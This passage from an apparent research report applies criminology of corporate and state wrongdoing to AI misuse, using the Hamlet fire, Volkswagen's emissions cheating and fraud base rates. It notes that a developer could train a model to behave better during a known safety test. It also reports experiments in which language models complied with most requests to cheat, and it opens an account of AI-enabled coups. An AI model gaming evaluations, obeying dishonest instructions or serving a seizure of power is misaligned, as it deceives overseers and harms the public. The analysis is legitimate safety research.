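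It is unclear how the catalysts combine. If deviance requires all three, then removing any one prevents it, and a strong regulator would be enough however much pressure firms were under. If the catalysts merely add up, a strong regulator lowers the risk, but enough pressure can still lead to deviance. Michalowski and Kramer write that deviance results from the catalysts "coming together", which suggests that all three are necessary, but they also describe people as "more susceptible", which suggests a matter of degree. Competition between AI developers is unlikely to ease soon, so most proposals for prevention focus on control. These proposals could prevent much more deviance if all three catalysts are necessary than if they merely add up.

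### The grid applied to the Hamlet fire

On the morning of 3 September 1991, maintenance workers at Imperial Food Products, which cooked chicken for restaurants, were repairing a hydraulic hose beside a large fryer. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Chicken Processing Plant Fires* (1991), the replacement hose was too long, so a worker cut it and attached one of the plant's own connectors. The connector came apart under pressure, and the fryer's gas burners ignited the spraying fluid. Smoke filled much of the plant in under two minutes. People ran to exits and found them locked. The fire killed 24 employees and a visiting salesman. Twelve of the dead had taken shelter in a walk-in cooler near a locked door but had not managed to seal the cooler against the smoke.

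Aulette and Michalowski analysed the societal, organisational and control contexts of the case. The facts fit into the nine cells of the fuller model roughly as follows.

| Level | Motivation | Opportunity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional environment | A poor town that needed the jobs, in a state that courted business | The owner could run the plant for 11 years without a business licence or registering with the state labour department | No state safety inspection in 11 years |
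| Organisation | Debts and losses at the company's other plants; managers added a shift and sped up the line | A habit of improvising repairs from spare parts; locked exits | No fire alarm, evacuation plan or drills |
| Personal interaction | Mechanics feared that a delay would anger the operations manager | Cutting the hose and leaving the fryer lit made for a faster repair | Workers talked a colleague out of complaining, since it might cost her the job |

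Every cell has an entry, as the model predicts, but poor towns and impatient managers are common, so they are less informative than the eleven years without an inspection. The reasons for that gap are only partly clear. North Carolina had run its own workplace safety programme since 1975, and by 1976 it had met every condition for final federal certification except the required number of enforcement staff (North Carolina General Assembly, *Workplace Safety Legislation*, 1992).

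Some evidence suggests that the state's apparent unwillingness to pay for inspectors is not the whole explanation. The State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card* lists headlines from the *News & Observer*, a newspaper in the state capital. Ten days after the fire, the paper reported that state cutbacks had cost $453,000 in federal funds. Five days later it reported that the labour department had been returning state money, with 13 percent of its budgets unspent since 1977. The labour commissioner disputed the story. If it was right, the department had failed to use money it already had, which the legislature's attitude to regulation does not explain. In November the paper reported a locked fire-escape door in the Labor Building itself, so exits are evidently sometimes locked even in workplaces without debts or a production line.

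Federal officials also had chances to intervene. An inspector in Pennsylvania who had dealt with blocked exits at another of the company's plants suggested that someone check Hamlet, but nobody did. Food inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture visited Hamlet every day. The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 1396* (1992), which did not pass, stated that one of them was in the plant on the morning of the fire and knew that an exit was locked. The door was locked to keep out flies, and according to the resolution, the inspector did not know it was a fire exit.

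The locked door fits the grid better than it fits the definition of state-facilitated crime, which requires collusion or a shared goal that strict regulation would hamper. The food inspector seems to have had neither. One agency's effort to keep food clean undid what another agency was supposed to enforce. This resembles structural secrecy, except that the information was lost between agencies rather than between levels of one agency. Several regulators will also oversee AI systems at once. A privacy authority might, for good reasons, require an agency to delete its logs after 30 days, which would destroy the evidence an auditor needs to discover misuse.

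Most studies of disasters lack a comparison case, but three months earlier a hydraulic failure had started a very similar fire beside a cooker from the same manufacturer at a Tyson Foods plant in North Little Rock, Arkansas. All 115 people got out within three minutes, and nobody was hurt. Tyson had put its cookers behind walls that could resist fire for two hours. It also required regular fire drills, even though they interrupted production and sometimes spoiled food.

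Tyson and Imperial sold similar products under some of the same market pressures, and they differed most clearly in their internal controls. The comparison is far from exact, because Tyson was the world's largest poultry company while Imperial was struggling to pay its creditors, the plants were in different states, and the U.S. Fire Administration got much of its account of Tyson's safety programme from Tyson. But it suggests that competition had not made disaster inevitable, and that a company can build controls well beyond what a weak regulator would enforce.

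The company's wrongdoing was clear without the concept of state-corporate crime. The labour department fined it $808,150, a state record, and its owner pleaded guilty to 25 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The concept also covers the government's share of the responsibility, which no criminal court tried.

The legislature responded by passing 11 workplace safety laws in 1992, which provided for more inspectors, targeted visits to high-risk employers and better protection for workers who complain. It had been illegal since 1973 for employers to punish such complaints, yet the Fire Administration repeated press reports that Hamlet's workers feared dismissal. Aulette and Michalowski concluded that safety laws are more symbolic than real without the political will to enforce them, and the history of the 1973 ban supports their conclusion.

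### Is it crime if it is legal?

Most of the conduct that researchers have studied as state-corporate crime broke no criminal law, as Michalowski and Kramer admit. Some of it broke regulations, and some, such as the invasion of Iraq, was fully authorised under national law. Paul Tappan, an American criminologist trained in law, long ago objected to using the word "crime" this broadly. *Crime or Social Harm* (Lasslett, 2010) quotes his complaint that "vague, omnibus concepts defining crime are a blight" on law and on any sociology that tries to be objective. Tappan wrote that a rebel could use such concepts to damn almost anyone as a criminal.

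Michalowski and Kramer agree with Sutherland that the powerful shape the law, so they argue that criminologists who accept the legal definition of crime let possible offenders decide what gets studied. They found that only 18 of the 575 articles in three leading criminology journals from 2000 to 2005 dealt with crimes by people who held economic or political power. They propose international law and human rights as standards for judging lawful conduct.

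This is a good answer, and it follows the rule of naming a norm that already existed and applied to the organisation, but they do not keep to it. Early in the chapter, they confine "criminal systems" to structures such as slavery and genocide, which international law has condemned. By the end, they call poverty and economic inequality "great crimes" when free-market policies cause them, without naming a norm that those policies violated. Tappan objected to this kind of labelling.

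Other scholars have dropped the word "crime" and study "social harm" instead. The choice of term makes little difference to prevention, because a safeguard works the same way whatever one calls the thing it prevents. It matters more after harm has occurred, because prosecutors can act only on an offence, and calling the harm a crime does not help people who lose their income to a lawful AI system.

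### What critics would change in the model

Christopher Mullins and Dawn Rothe, who studied the genocide in Darfur, wanted to add an international level to the grid. The grid already lists reactions abroad under control, which is probably enough for a chicken plant but looks inadequate for companies that can move. Tombs and Whyte, in *The Shifting Imaginaries of Corporate Crime*, describe firms that choose countries with the most favourable rules, and governments that exempt whole industrial zones from labour and safety law to attract them. An AI developer that could put its data centres in any of several countries has the same bargaining power, so the international level includes opportunities for wrongdoing as well as controls on it.

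Mullins and Rothe also wanted to separate constraints from controls. In Lasslett's summary, a constraint is a barrier that someone meets when starting or carrying out an illegal action. A model that refuses to help the police compile a list of protesters would be a constraint, whereas a court that might punish the police two years later would be a control. The distinction is useful for AI because the two fail in different ways. An agency with its own copy of a model can retrain it to stop refusing, which removes the constraint but not the control. The control fails if nobody brings the case to court.

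Lasslett's own criticism is more fundamental. The grid shows researchers where to look, but Lasslett argues that it does not identify the social forces that produce what they find there, and that classical Marxism could. The criticism of the grid is fair, because we can know that Imperial had debts, impatient managers and no inspector without knowing which of these mattered.

Marxism does not settle that either. It may explain why governments in general go easy on profitable firms, but Imperial and Tyson were both capitalist companies, and only Tyson ran fire drills. Lasslett concedes in a longer critique, *Scientific Method and the Crimes of the Powerful* (2010), that researchers who work without Marxism have still made significant contributions.

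The American criminologist Michael Lynch and a co-author raised a more damaging problem in 2012. They were criticising state crime theory, but the criticism also applies to the grid. They argued that the theory grows to fit each new case, offers no hypotheses to test, and draws only on cases in which a state crime occurred. The grid has more than 40 entries, and a determined researcher could find something to put in every cell for almost any large organisation, including Tyson.

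Michalowski and Kramer defend state-corporate crime as a "sensitizing concept", one that directs attention to things researchers might otherwise miss. On that defence, they can't claim to have shown how much each factor raises the risk. An AI auditor could use the grid as a checklist, but not to calculate how likely an agency is to misuse a model.

Tombs and Whyte argue that corporate crime happens "not because the state is disobeyed, but generally because the state is obeyed". They do not think the state's usual fault is a failure to police. Companies exist only because the law creates them, and governments license much of the pollution that kills people. Tombs and Whyte estimate that Britain has 1,200 to 1,500 fatal injuries at work each year, most of them probably involving a breach of the law, and only 80 to 90 successful prosecutions.

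Those figures are better evidence of weak enforcement than of obedience, and at Hamlet the owner plainly disobeyed. Also, if every corporate crime implicates the state to some extent, the term "state-corporate" no longer distinguishes some corporate crimes from others. Michalowski and Kramer avoid this problem by studying specific moments when political and economic interests met and produced a demonstrable harm. Still, Tombs and Whyte are right that a government can do more than ignore wrongdoing. A government that funds an AI developer, buys its models and writes the rules for their use has helped to create the conditions in which the developer works, and stricter enforcement of those rules would not change that.

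### Criminologists on AI

Some criminologists have begun to study how institutions cause harm through AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Capitalism, and the Logic of Harm*, Hart, Bavin and Lynes (2025) analysed 224 sources and argued that criminology should look beyond malicious individuals to the ways AI changes work, government and social control. They sort the harms into four types: datafication, algorithmic governance, operational harms and existential harms. They argue that the underlying cause is a capitalist logic of efficiency and control, which has corrupted the good AI was intended to do.

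This supports the organisational threat model's choice of suspects, but a cause as general as capitalism cannot explain why one benefits agency misuses a system and another does not. The harms Hart and colleagues emphasise, growing inequality and workers' loss of autonomy, also do not depend on advanced models, since fairly simple software can cause both.

The case studies behind the state-corporate model are older still. They concern a space shuttle, a poultry plant, weapons factories, an airliner, car tyres and a war. The grid's only entry on computing is listed among an organisation's opportunities. Barkett and colleagues write about the developers of frontier models, but they start from the normalisation of deviance, a theory of what happens inside organisations. This literature offers evidence only by analogy about what might happen between such a developer and a government that depends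 on it.

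## Deliberate corporate wrongdoing: how common it is and what predicts it

The normalisation of deviance explains wrongdoing by people who do not think they are doing wrong, but some offenders know that they are. The usual account of these offenders is the amoral calculator model, which Vaughan credits to a 1984 paper by Robert Kagan and John Scholz.

### The deterrence inequality

Let *G* be the firm's gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance that the authorities detect and punish the offence, and *F* the penalty. A firm that cares only about money breaks the rule when

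*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose a company can save $50 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. The regulator has a one in three chance of finding out, and the fine is $100 million. The expected penalty is about $33 million, so skipping the tests gains the company about $17 million on average. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $150 million, which is the savings divided by the chance of being caught (*G*/*p*).

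Fines can be too small to make breaking the law unprofitable. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that the largest violations of the US Clean Air Act remain profitable after the fines. Shareholders can then treat the penalty as a cost of doing business.

Governments can punish managers personally instead, but companies can adjust to that too. Suppose the manager who would skip the tests owns 1 percent of the company and risks a personal fine of $1 million. The manager's share of the $17 million is about $170,000, less than the expected fine of $333,000, so the manager runs the tests. If the board raises the manager's stake to 3 percent, the share rises to about $500,000 and skipping the tests pays again. In Admati and colleagues' model, pay contracts can partly or fully offset fines on managers in this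 way. The model does not show how often boards do this, but a board need not intend it, since any pay scheme that rewards profit strongly enough has the same effect.

### When the harm is larger than the company

The inequality assumes that the firm can pay the fine. A firm with assets *A* cannot lose more than *A*, so the condition becomes

*G* > *p* × min(*F*, *A*)

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model without a legally required safeguard. The release has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a court would certainly trace the harm to the developer. The expected harm is $5 billion, five times the gain. But the developer can lose at most the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million, and it releases the model. Raising the penalty from $20 billion to $500 billion would not change that decision.

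The developer would also spend too little on precautions. A safeguard that costs $300 million and halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $100 million.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this limit weakens the firm's reason to take care, and Shavell (2005) adds that such firms will engage in risky activities too often. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the problem to frontier AI and cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability.

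The limit matters less for a developer that belongs to one of the largest technology companies than for a start-up. It also applies only to money. Managers can still go to prison, and a catastrophe would affect them too. So the argument shows only that the prospect of damages would not stop a developer from taking the gamble, not that it would take it.

The inequality fits government agencies less well. Fining an agency mostly moves public money between accounts, and its gains are more likely to be arrests, savings or votes than profit. An official could still weigh these gains against the chance of a scandal, but there is no obvious way to quantify the comparison.

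### Volkswagen's test-beating software

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. According to the statement of facts the company admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017) with the Department of Justice, supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software that recognised the official emissions test, which followed a published driving pattern. The car met the limits during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

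The engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was purely a way to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" in that form. That autumn, other engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. In November the head of department decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. Audi's engineers also cheated on a larger engine, partly because proper emission control would have needed a bigger tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid, which would have reduced luggage space.

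In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three cars on the road, and that two of them, both Volkswagens, had emitted up to about 40 times the legal emissions limit. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to conceal the software that made the cars behave differently during tests, while appearing to cooperate. Staff gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator about the difference. Other employees destroyed documents. By then Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 cars with the software in the United States.

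An investigator looking for gradual drift away from the rules would have missed most of what happened at Volkswagen. NASA's engineers believed they were following the rules, and warnings weakened as they moved up the hierarchy. Volkswagen's engineers described the violation in writing before the cars went on sale. Better reporting channels would not have helped, because their objections had already reached someone with the power to stop it. The official test results would not have shown a growing departure from the emissions limits either, because the cars kept passing.

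The case is stronger evidence of deceit than of calculation. The statement of facts does not describe anyone in 2006 comparing likely fines with likely profits. It first mentions fines in its account of a briefing in April 2014, when the cars had been on the road for years. An instruction not to get caught shows that the speaker knew detection was possible, but not that anyone had estimated how likely it was. The statement is also a negotiated document, and it generally uses "supervisors" to mean staff below the management board, so it is a poor guide to what the board knew.

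When a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers over the diesel scandal, Euronews (2025) put the company's total bill at more than €33 billion in fines and compensation. One of the managers received four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). If the chance of detection had been one in ten, the expected cost would have been €3.3 billion, so the size of the bill does not prove that Volkswagen should have expected the fraud to lose money.

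The evidence from other cases is also mixed. Vaughan cites two in favour of the model. Executives who fixed the price of heavy electrical equipment said they knew it was illegal, and documents at Ford compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a car involved in fatal accidents, with a monetary value for the lives that a redesign would save. But the criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Surveys of managers do little to settle the matter, because researchers usually tell respondents that the act is a violation and what consequences they might face, while a manager at work may never consider either.

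### How much fraud goes undetected

Counts of known offences leave out those that nobody detected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much goes undetected at large American companies. The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, which led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies, and all of them suddenly had new auditors, suspicious journalists and hostile investors going through their accounts. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. It counted only misconduct that began before Enron's collapse and came to light by the end of 2003.

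If the two groups had offended equally often, and if the extra scrutiny exposed everything at Andersen's former clients, then

share normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The estimated detection rate was 29 percent based on fraud that auditors uncovered and 34 percent based on accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors. Pooling the two gave 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud (misleading investors) that somebody later detected. Dividing that figure by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 percent for all securities fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. The same method suggests that 41 percent misstated their accounts, although Dyck and colleagues caution that some of those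 misstatements may not have mattered much.

If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other firms, the method would overstate how much fraud went undetected elsewhere. The study compared the two groups on eight measures for the years before the collapse and found no sign of this. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, former Andersen clients and other firms had similar rates of exposed misconduct. If the new auditors missed some fraud, the true total is higher than the estimate.

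The 10 percent figure is slightly less certain than the 0.33 detection rate behind it. That rate comes from misconduct that auditors are good at finding, but the securities fraud cases include things like failing to tell investors about price-fixing. The study's detection rate for that wider group is 0.47, which would make the total about 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues reasonably argue that 0.47 is too high, because even a suspicious auditor would often miss price-fixing, so 7 percent is a safer minimum than 10 percent.

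The companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved intent, and some may have been honest mistakes. The data also end in 2005. Other estimates that Dyck and colleagues collected are mostly higher. A survey of 169 finance chiefs suggested that 18 percent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and by one statistical model that counts any manipulation of accounts, 73 percent of chief executives do it. Much of the variation comes from what each researcher counts.

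### Failing industries and successful firms

If firms offend because they need money, struggling ones should offend more. McKendall and Wagner (1997), in *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, tested this using detected violations of federal environmental law by 80 American industrial firms. Firms in less profitable industries had more serious violations. The firm's own profitability, size, complexity, decentralisation and ethical climate, and the concentration of its industry, predicted serious violations only in combination with other factors. None of the factors predicted minor violations.

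The results suggest that the effects of motivation, opportunity and weak control in Michalowski and Kramer's model of state-corporate crime do not simply add up, since the effect of one factor depended on others. But seven factors can form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so with only 80 firms some combinations could look important by chance.

Success can also lead to offending. Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, studied manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Firms were more likely to act illegally when they had exceeded their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. The effect of exceeding outsiders' expectations was stronger for prominent firms. The study explains these results by loss aversion and hubris. Managers who have done very well hate to fall below the high standard they have to keep up, and they may also come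 to think they can get away with more.

The two studies are compatible because one compares industries by profit and the other compares firms with their targets. A firm can have low profits and still beat its target, or have high profits and miss it. But a theory in which both hardship and success lead to crime is hard to disprove and gives little help in choosing which firms to watch. The narrower practical lesson from Mishina and colleagues is that a good record and strong results do not justify lighter supervision.

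Detection may explain part of the link with prominence, since well-known firms attract more journalists and investigators. According to the Academy of Management's *Why Some Corporate Misconduct Fails to Show on the Media's Radar*, reporters also prefer stories in which several high-status firms in the same industry have done the same thing, because this suggests a trend. A firm whose misconduct fits no trend may get less attention.

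### What the base rates say about AI developers

If five developers each independently had the 10 percent annual rate of securities fraud that Dyck and colleagues estimated, the chance that at least one was committing fraud in a given year would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The estimate's confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent gives a range of 30 to 53 percent.

Nobody has shown that the rate applies to AI developers. It comes from large listed companies about two decades ago, and the few firms competing to develop AI face similar pressures, so their conduct would not be independent. Still, the rate shows that deceit by large, respectable companies is common enough that an outsider should not start by ruling it out.

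Estimates of corporate fraud don't show how often companies take part in catastrophic misuse, such as helping with a coup or a biological weapon. A manager who inflates quarterly earnings has not shown any willingness to do either, and such acts are too rare for any sample of companies to measure their frequency well. The fraud sample is also a poor guide to misuse inside an AI developer, which may have no equivalent of the new auditors who examined the books of Andersen's former clients.

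The estimates apply most directly to misrepresentation, such as a developer misleading investors, customers or a regulator about how safe its models are. A developer could use Volkswagen's method almost unchanged, by training a model to recognise a regulator's published safety test and behave better during the test so that it passes.

### How calculation and drift follow one another

Volkswagen's fraud began with a decision, but engineers later came to fix the illegal software much as they would have fixed any other faulty component. In 2012 exhaust parts were failing in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the parts. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and detected a test from the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car on test rollers. Volkswagen later installed the change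 in customers' cars during maintenance and told the customers that it was an improvement.

The deceit never became fully normal, though. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software, which people who thought they were complying with the rules would have had little reason to do. Some engineers objected again before a supervisor approved the steering-wheel function in April 2013.

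A company that drifts into an offence without noticing may choose to hide it once it finds out, even if it would never have chosen to commit it. Suppose its lawyers discover that it faces a fine of $600 million. Confessing costs $600 million for certain. If the company hides the offence, it has a one in three chance of getting caught and paying double, so the expected cost is $400 million. Prosecutors offer discounts for confession to change this calculation, but Admati and colleagues find that deep discounts can make misconduct more profitable.

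A remedy for deliberate wrongdoing may do little against wrongdoing that a group has come to accept, and vice versa. A larger fine can influence someone who is weighing the risk of being fined, but not someone who doesn't believe the conduct is an offence. That person needs somebody from outside the group to question the conduct. The same outsider would achieve little against a manager who knows the conduct is illegal and has decided to hide it, unless the outsider can inspect the work without the manager's help. The West Virginia researchers were able to do this by measuring exhaust emissions on an ordinary road, which did not require them to know whether anyone at Volkswagen had meant to cheat.

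## Why staff take part in wrongdoing, and what changes when AI does the work

Volkswagen's supervisors relied on engineers to write the software that cheated the emissions test. Several engineers objected, but others did the work. Premise 4 of the threat model is that AI removes this dependence on other people. That change matters only if the dependence used to prevent some wrongdoing, so we need to know why ordinary staff take part and what happens when they refuse.

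### Crimes of obedience

The social psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton used the term "crime of obedience" for an act that people commit on orders from authority and that the wider community considers illegal or immoral. The order need not be explicit. Kelman (2005) explains in *The policy context of torture* that it is enough for people to have good reason to believe their superiors expect the act or will at least tolerate it. Kelman pairs each crime of obedience with a crime of authority, in which superiors give the order, set the policy or avoid looking at how others carry it out.

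Kelman and Hamilton's main case is the massacre at My Lai on 16 March 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. *The My Lai Massacre* (Kelman and Hamilton, 1989) notes that army investigators found "no significant deviation from the average" in the company's men. Apparently nobody issued written orders. The officers who planned the operation said that all the civilians would be at the market, and the colonel in charge did not say what to do with any who had stayed. The company's captain briefed the men at the end of a funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap. Lieutenant William Calley, who directed the mass executions, testified that his orders were to destroy the enemy and that he had classed men, women and children as enemy soldiers. Investigators examined the conduct of more than thirty people, but only Calley was convicted.

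Kelman and Hamilton found little evidence that sadism or hatred drives most people who take part in massacres. They identified three processes that weaken people's normal inhibitions against such violence.

Authorisation removes people's sense that they have a choice. If a legitimate authority orders or permits an act, the duty to obey replaces ordinary morality, and people feel little responsibility for the result. In Vietnam the army measured success by the number of enemy dead and commonly counted any Vietnamese its soldiers killed as enemy, so Calley could expect approval even without an order.

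Routinisation breaks the work into small, regular steps, so people have fewer decisions to make and keep their attention on doing the job properly. Each office also sees the others processing papers and exchanging memos as usual, and concludes that the whole enterprise must be legitimate.

People who dehumanise their victims stop seeing them as distinct people with lives to lead (identity) or as members of a network of people who care about one another (community). A benefits office could produce a mild version of this without any hatred if its staff only ever saw claimants as risk scores.

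People also find it harder to stop once they have started. Worry that an act is criminal may deter someone at first, but once they have taken part, the same worry gives them a reason to justify the act and avoid its consequences. This may be why some Volkswagen employees who knew about the software went on to destroy documents.

Obedience is not the only explanation. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and many obeyed to the end. Mastroianni, in *Obedience in Perspective*, argues that obedience played a part in the Holocaust but is too narrow an explanation for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* presents a rival view, that people take part because they identify with the cause. Kelman's account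 of torture is consistent with this view, since it describes torturers who believe they are protecting the state from ruthless enemies.

The disagreement affects how much difference AI would make. Replacing people who obey reluctantly with machines removes a check, because they may refuse at some point, but people who believe in the cause provide little of a check to begin with. If an AI developer's staff sincerely think the world will be safer with their company winning the race, the company may not need machines to get their cooperation.

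### Excuses and how newcomers learn them

Most people who take part in wrongdoing want to keep thinking well of themselves, and rationalisations let them. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), a paper on juvenile delinquents. Offenders deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, say the victim deserved it, call their accusers hypocrites, or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as to friends. Sykes and Matza thought that delinquents largely shared conventional morality, and that the excuses came before the offence and made it possible. The second claim is hard to test, because researchers usually hear the excuses after the offence.

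The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand applied the idea to companies in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003). They argued that corruption lasts because three processes reinforce one another. One is institutionalisation, in which the first corrupt act, often by someone senior, succeeds and becomes routine, so that later employees repeat it without ever deciding to. Another is rationalisation, in which employees excuse what they do. Ashforth and Anand added several excuses to the list, including that the practice is technically legal, that competitors do worse, and that years of good work have earned a little leeway.

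Newcomers learn all this through socialisation. Sometimes rewards gradually change a new employee's opinion of the practice. Sometimes the employee is drawn in by steps so small that none seems worth refusing. Sometimes the employee faces a dilemma, such as a target that nobody can meet honestly, and accepts a minor wrong as the way out. A close-knit group makes socialisation easier because it offers friendship along with excuses for the practice, and because people who can't accept the practice tend to leave.

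Their theory explains how a practice can outlast the people who started it. But it synthesises earlier research, much of it on organisations where corruption had already taken hold, so we cannot use it to estimate how often newcomers refuse and the practice dies out.

AI offers staff a new way to deny responsibility. A caseworker can blame the score, a manager can blame the model, and an engineer can say that the model only learned from data. AI could also make socialisation unnecessary. A manager may need months to get new employees to accept a dubious practice, and some of them will resign. If a compliant model does the work instead, the manager can add the practice to every copy's instructions in an afternoon.

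### What refusals and leaks can stop

Several soldiers at My Lai refused to kill. Private James Dursi stood still while another soldier, who was crying, shouted at him to fire. Ronald Grzesik testified that he refused an order from Calley to "finish them off". Neither refusal stopped the killing, since Calley fired too and others obeyed him.

Two people outside Calley's chain of command achieved more. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed near the villagers, told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if the soldiers shot at the Vietnamese, and stood between the two groups until other helicopters took the villagers away. Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been at My Lai, heard about the massacre from friends who had. About a year later he wrote to thirty officials and members of Congress, which led to the investigation. At Volkswagen, too, managers overruled the engineers who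 objected. The fraud came to light only after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road and an employee talked to California's regulator.

A simple model helps show why refusing and telling have different effects. Suppose a scheme needs the help of five particular people, and each has a 40 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.4^5, or about 1 percent. But if the leader can choose any five people from a staff of fifty, about twenty of whom would agree, refusals alone would not stop the scheme.

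Now suppose that each person who knows about the scheme has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

With fifty people, that is about 64 percent, and with three it is about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and real people influence one another. One refusal can embolden the next person, while silence from colleagues discourages them. Still, in an ordinary firm or agency, losing witnesses could matter more than losing people who refuse.

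Coup plotters, by contrast, often need particular units to act at a particular moment. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Premise 4 therefore contains two claims, that AI reduces the number of people who have to agree and that it reduces the number who know.

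### Experiments on asking machines to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that provide the best experimental evidence on the first claim. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

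In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. In the second, with 801 people, those who could delegate were free to report for themselves instead, and about half of them delegated. The results for people who delegated were very similar in both studies.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
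| Without a machine | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number that the program would report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest dataset | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how uncomfortable people feel about being dishonest. A person who sets a dial towards profit can benefit from a lie without ever spelling it out. This explanation fits the last two rows better than the fall from 95 to 75 percent, which the researchers had not expected. Someone who writes a rule that turns every 1 into a 6 has still spelled out the lie. Perhaps writing a rule once feels less like lying than entering false numbers ten times.

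The 15 percent figure does not show that 85 percent of people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. The main result does not depend on this classification, because it also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported and when they changed the labels on the dial.

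Setting goals is the most worrying way for an organisation to instruct an AI system, because managers set goals all the time. A minister might tell an agency's AI system to cut benefit fraud by a fifth, which is an ordinary political instruction. The system could then meet the target by wrongly cutting off people who are unlikely to appeal, without the minister ever having suggested it.

In the third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in plain language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions requested some dishonesty, according to the people who wrote them, and there was no evidence that people asked more of machines. The human and machine agents differed much more in their behaviour. The researchers paid another 975 people to follow the instructions as human agents, but many refused to cheat. When the researchers gave requests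 for full cheating to four language models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 percent.

A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35 percent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. This time they wanted slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents, intending machines to declare 82.9 percent of income on average and human agents 85.0 percent. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task.

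The researchers also tested three messages meant to make the models refuse: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die task, three of the four models still usually cheated under every other arrangement, and only GPT-4, the oldest, usually refused whichever message it received. A ban at the end of the request is still a weak safeguard against an organisation, because whoever operates the system decides whether to include it.

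In another experiment, participants could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An agency that compares several models before buying one could make the same choice, even if it notices only that one model raises fewer objections.

These results partly support premise 4. The stakes were only a few cents, and the models are now far out of date, so their rates of obedience are weak evidence about current systems. The human agents were also strangers working online, with no boss, career or colleagues, so Kelman and Hamilton's three processes were mostly absent. Employees subject to those processes might obey much more often, so the difference between people and machines inside a real organisation could be smaller than in the experiments.

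### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to its most extreme case, the seizure of a country. So far, this has required soldiers to use or threaten force and officials to keep the government running, and these people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group, or perhaps even one person, could seize power. The paper describes three ways this could become possible.

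- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could insist that military and administrative AI systems follow the leader's orders, with no exception for orders that break the law. Each system might look like a sensible way to speed up decisions.
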